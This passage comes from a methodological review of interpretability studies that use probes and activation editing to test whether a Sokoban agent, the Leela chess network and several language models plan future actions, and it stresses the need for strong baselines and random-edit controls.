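| Target | Memory, one square | Memory, 3 × 3 squares | Board, one square | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The probes on memory easily outperform the board baselines, but those baselines are weak. A linear probe on a 3 × 3 patch of the board can't compute a route from a box to a distant target, while the network's memory at a single square combines information from many squares. A better reference would assign each box to a target and compute the shortest route between them. If that forecast had a macro F1 of 0.85, the skill of the 3 × 3 memory probe for boxes would drop from about nine tenths to about two thirds. When Chung and colleagues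 gave their predictor the whole board, adding DRC's hidden states improved its forecasts only moderately.

The probes might also have decoded the solution to the puzzle rather than what this agent will do. The two differ when the agent makes a mistake. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. In their examples with the longest corridors, the decoded route at first included this push, which the agent makes if it has to act at once. A forecast of the correct solution would have missed the push, but a greedy forecast that moves each box to the nearest target would have predicted it. The greedy forecast therefore belongs on the list of reference forecasts too.

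In concurrent work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) trained a similar network and tested it on harder levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 of 0.86 and correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

This horizon is twice the one Silva and colleagues report for coding agents, but the 90% figure covers only moves that took place, so it leaves out false alarms. The F1 score counts false alarms but is an average over all steps. The labels also stay the same over many steps. If the agent pushes a box off a square for the first time at step 60, that square has the same label at all 59 earlier steps. A probe that decodes the push at step 6 and never changes its answer is scored correct more than 50 times for that one push.

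### Extra time to think

Forcing the agent to wait helps separate computation from observation, because nothing on the board changes while it waits. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra memory updates. The macro F1 for both targets rose over these updates. New observations can't explain the rise, and neither can a plan that the network formed at the first update and then kept. The plan may have become more accurate, or the same plan may have become easier for a linear probe to read.

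The corridor levels suggest that the plan itself improves. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 waiting steps to solve at least half the levels. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign of search, since searching backwards from the far end takes longer in a longer corridor. However, the network's layers mostly combine neighbouring squares, so information about the far end might need several updates to reach the entrance even without search. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that their network scores competing plans and picks the best, and found none, although they have low confidence in this result.

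Their network also seems to take extra steps to gain time for planning. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the decoded plan had an F1 of 0.51, against 0.68 at comparable steps elsewhere, and it then improved faster per step (by 0.0096 against 0.0060). The faster improvement alone is weak evidence, because a worse plan has more room to improve. Stronger evidence is that forcing the network to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The wait also raised the share of solved levels by 4.7%.

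### Editing the represented plan

An intervention can test whether the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode, which the evidence so far does not establish. A probe's weights for "left" form a direction in activation space, and adding this direction to the hidden state at a square raises the probe's output for "left" there. If the agent uses the encoding, it should then take the route in the edited plan. It should also do so more often than after random edits of the same size at the same squares and steps, since any large disturbance can push an agent off its usual path.

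Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent can walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it can push a box along either kind of route. Without edits, the agent uses the short route. They edited its hidden state by adding the trained probe's weights for "never" at the squares of the short route, and those for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

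| Edited route | Layer | Success with probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For box routes at layer 1, random edits succeeded more than half as often as the probe's edits, so without this control the probe's 56.2% success rate would look like stronger evidence than it is. The random results for the agent's route also varied so much across the five untrained probes that at least one must have succeeded in more than half the levels. At layer 3, the margins over random edits are large enough to leave little doubt that the probe's directions have a specific effect.

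Another experiment is harder to explain as mere disruption. Bush and colleagues made 200 corridor levels that the agent never solves unless it waits first. When they added the right part of the plan to its memory, it solved many of them without the extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits at 24,000 moments from ordinary hard levels, a much less convenient setting. Their method sets the probe's output for the desired direction to a chosen value and its outputs for the other directions to zero.

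| Target | Probe's F1 | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 0.86 | 49.3% |
| Direction of agent | 0.72 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 0.54 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box forecasts slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but edits along either have almost no effect. Edits to box directions work about half the time. Some may fail because they would get a box stuck, since the network tended not to follow edits of that kind. When any one of the three alternative directions counted as a success, the success rate rose to 82.5%. However, the comparison is with no edit rather than a random edit, and Bush and colleagues' results show that random edits can have a considerable effect.

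The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's own direction, since edits succeeded over 90% of the time in one and 7% in the other. But they used different levels and methods. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, while Bush and colleagues also marked the whole short route as "never" at every step.

An edit can work by changing the network's information about the present, which is a problem for interventions in general. A network that avoids squares marked "never" might be treating them as blocked, as if someone had added a wall. The edit would then have changed the network's representation of the board, and the new route would follow from that. When Bush and colleagues tried the edits without the "never" marks, success fell much more for the agent's route than for box routes, so this explanation is more plausible for the agent's route. One could check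 it by training a probe for walls and seeing whether the edits change its output.

An edited plan can also be short-lived. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed that instead. The edited hidden state had controlled the agent's moves for a while but poorly predicted where it would end up.

### Two moves ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, using only its policy network, which computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass over the board. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. A probe given the first move's destination square and the network's activations from the starting position predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy,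 compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

The random copy shows that the probe didn't solve the puzzles by itself, but not how well another forecaster could guess the third move from the board. A weaker engine is the natural comparison, but it would do badly here because of how the puzzles were chosen. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded any in which a small network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50% when its turn came, which left 22,500 puzzles. This is a sensible way to find positions where look-ahead is likely, but it selects them partly by what Leela will do later, so the 92% doesn't apply to ordinary play.

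The causal evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a slightly different board. The researchers chose changes to the board that ruined the correct first move without much affecting the small network's output. Patching the third move's destination square at layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55.

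So the network's choice depends on the destination of the player's second move, the third move overall. But that square might matter because the opponent's king is weak there in the present position, which a strong player could notice without working through the moves. A second result makes this explanation less likely. One attention head, a component that copies information between squares, often passes information from the third move's destination to the first's. Blocking this single connection reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together.

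Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the probes to the fifth and seventh moves. Accuracy fell with distance and was low at the seventh move, though above that of a random network. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the network compares where the two lines lead. Cruz does not settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

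Cruz's probes could decode the opponent's replies (the second and fourth moves) to some extent, but patching squares used only by those moves had no significant direct effect.

### When the network doesn't play the move it found

Leela sometimes computes a correct line and then plays something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities. In 8,648 puzzles that passed nearly the same filters, the winning move had the highest probability at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The winning line usually included a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

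Every test Jenner and colleagues used still detected look-ahead in these puzzles. Probes decoded the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Patching and blocking the same attention connection had their usual effects on the winning move's probability.

However, the decoded move is nearly useless as a forecast of the network's behaviour, because the network plays a different first move and the decoded third move will probably never come up. The 79% measures agreement with the puzzle's solution. In Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the filters ensured that the solution matched the network's own play.

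Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They computed a direction that reduces the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats and added it at layer 13, which recovered 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. They chose the strength of the edit on half of that set and tested it on the other half. They did the same with 50 random directions, which performed much worse.

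This edit is well controlled and has a predicted effect, but it involves no representation of a future move. It changes a general preference for bold moves, which happen to work well in puzzles. In the general set, it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover solutions the network had already found.

### Rhymes in language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) first tested how far ahead probes can predict tokens in ordinary text, using Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, no probe at any layer of any model did better than a baseline based only on how common each token is.

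This baseline is the base rate for text, and without it the eight-token score might have been mistaken for foresight. However, the result is weak evidence that the models contain no information about the eighth token, because the probe had too little training data for its size. A linear probe that chooses among Qwen's 151,936 tokens from 5,120 activations has about 780 million weights, and the 1,000 training texts provided only about 100,000 examples.

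Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The models received a first line ending in a word such as "fright" and wrote the second. Probes on the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyme, predicted the rhyming word far better than they had predicted the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text. They also did better at the line break than at the following tokens, which are closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma family, the largest gap between the line break and the next token grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

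The reference for a couplet should be a table of the most common rhymes for each first-line ending rather than the most common token, because anyone who has read "fright" can guess "night" or "light". Ma and Rui don't use such a table, but their probes on the first line's last word suggest that it would do well. Those probes are most accurate in early layers, where the hidden state probably contains little more than the word itself. The hidden state at the line break may simply hold a copy of "fright", and Ma and Rui mention this kind of passive build-up as a possible explanation.

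They then replaced the hidden states at one position with those from a prompt whose first line had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they did this at all layers. Each figure comes from 100 completions.

| Model | Replaced at last word | Replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
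| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to changes at the line break. The effect never exceeded 7% in the others, even though probes on the largest of them could decode the rhyme there. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and replacing a single layer at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the 100 completions came from only five pairs of prompts.

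Ma and Rui ran controls at the last word, inserting zeros or a hidden state from an unrelated sentence, and almost none of the completions took the new rhyme. These controls are less direct evidence that the effect at the line break is specific. They found that five attention heads could produce nearly the full effect at the line break, while random sets of heads produced none.

The other models may still use the line break despite their near-zero results. They can also use the original rhyme word a few tokens earlier, which may override whatever the edit changed. Replacing the two positions separately and then together would help to test this.

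Even the result for Gemma-3-27B may not involve a future word. The edit changes which sound the second line ends in, so the hidden state at the line break could contain only an instruction such as "rhyme with *-ight*", which is a fact about the first line. A test for a planned word could swap hidden states between two prompts that have the same rhyme sound but usually lead to different final words. If swapping the states also swaps the final words, the states contain more than the sound.

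### Forecasting skill and causal effect

Successfully changing an agent's behavior by editing its hidden states does not measure their forecasting skill. Turning a car's steering wheel changes where the car goes, but the wheel's current angle is a poor guide to where the car will be in ten minutes. An edit's success rate also depends on how strong the edit is, and a forecast has no equivalent setting. Hidden states can therefore show successful edits, forecasting skill, both or neither.

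| Probe beats the best reference | Edits beat matched random edits | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The hidden state contains information about the future, and what the edit changes affects the agent's behaviour. |
| yes | no | An observer can forecast from the hidden state, but there is no evidence that the agent uses this encoding. |
| no | yes | The encoding influences behaviour, perhaps as a fact about the present or a general preference. There is no evidence of foresight. |
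| no | no | This probe and this edit found nothing. Another layer, probe or edit might. |

Box routes in Sokoban come closest to the first row. The probes forecast well, improve while the board stands still, and provide directions that can be used to steer the agent. They still need to predict better than a route computed from the whole board. Even if they do, the same direction in the hidden state could encode both a future push and a present obstacle, and only the obstacle information might affect the agent. Edits to the hidden state that change the decoded route but not the decoded walls or boxes would reduce this doubt.

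The rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B may belong in the second row of the table, if it predicts better than a list of common rhymes. The edit against safe play in chess fits the third row. The coding-agent probes can't be placed yet, because Silva and colleagues neither compared them with a forecast of no change nor edited the hidden states.

One experiment could provide both kinds of evidence. After each edit, researchers would record the probe's new forecast for the following steps, let the agent continue without further edits, and score the forecast against what the agent does. The edited plan would have to still predict the agent's actions after the editing stops, and in Taufeeque and colleagues' network it usually did not.
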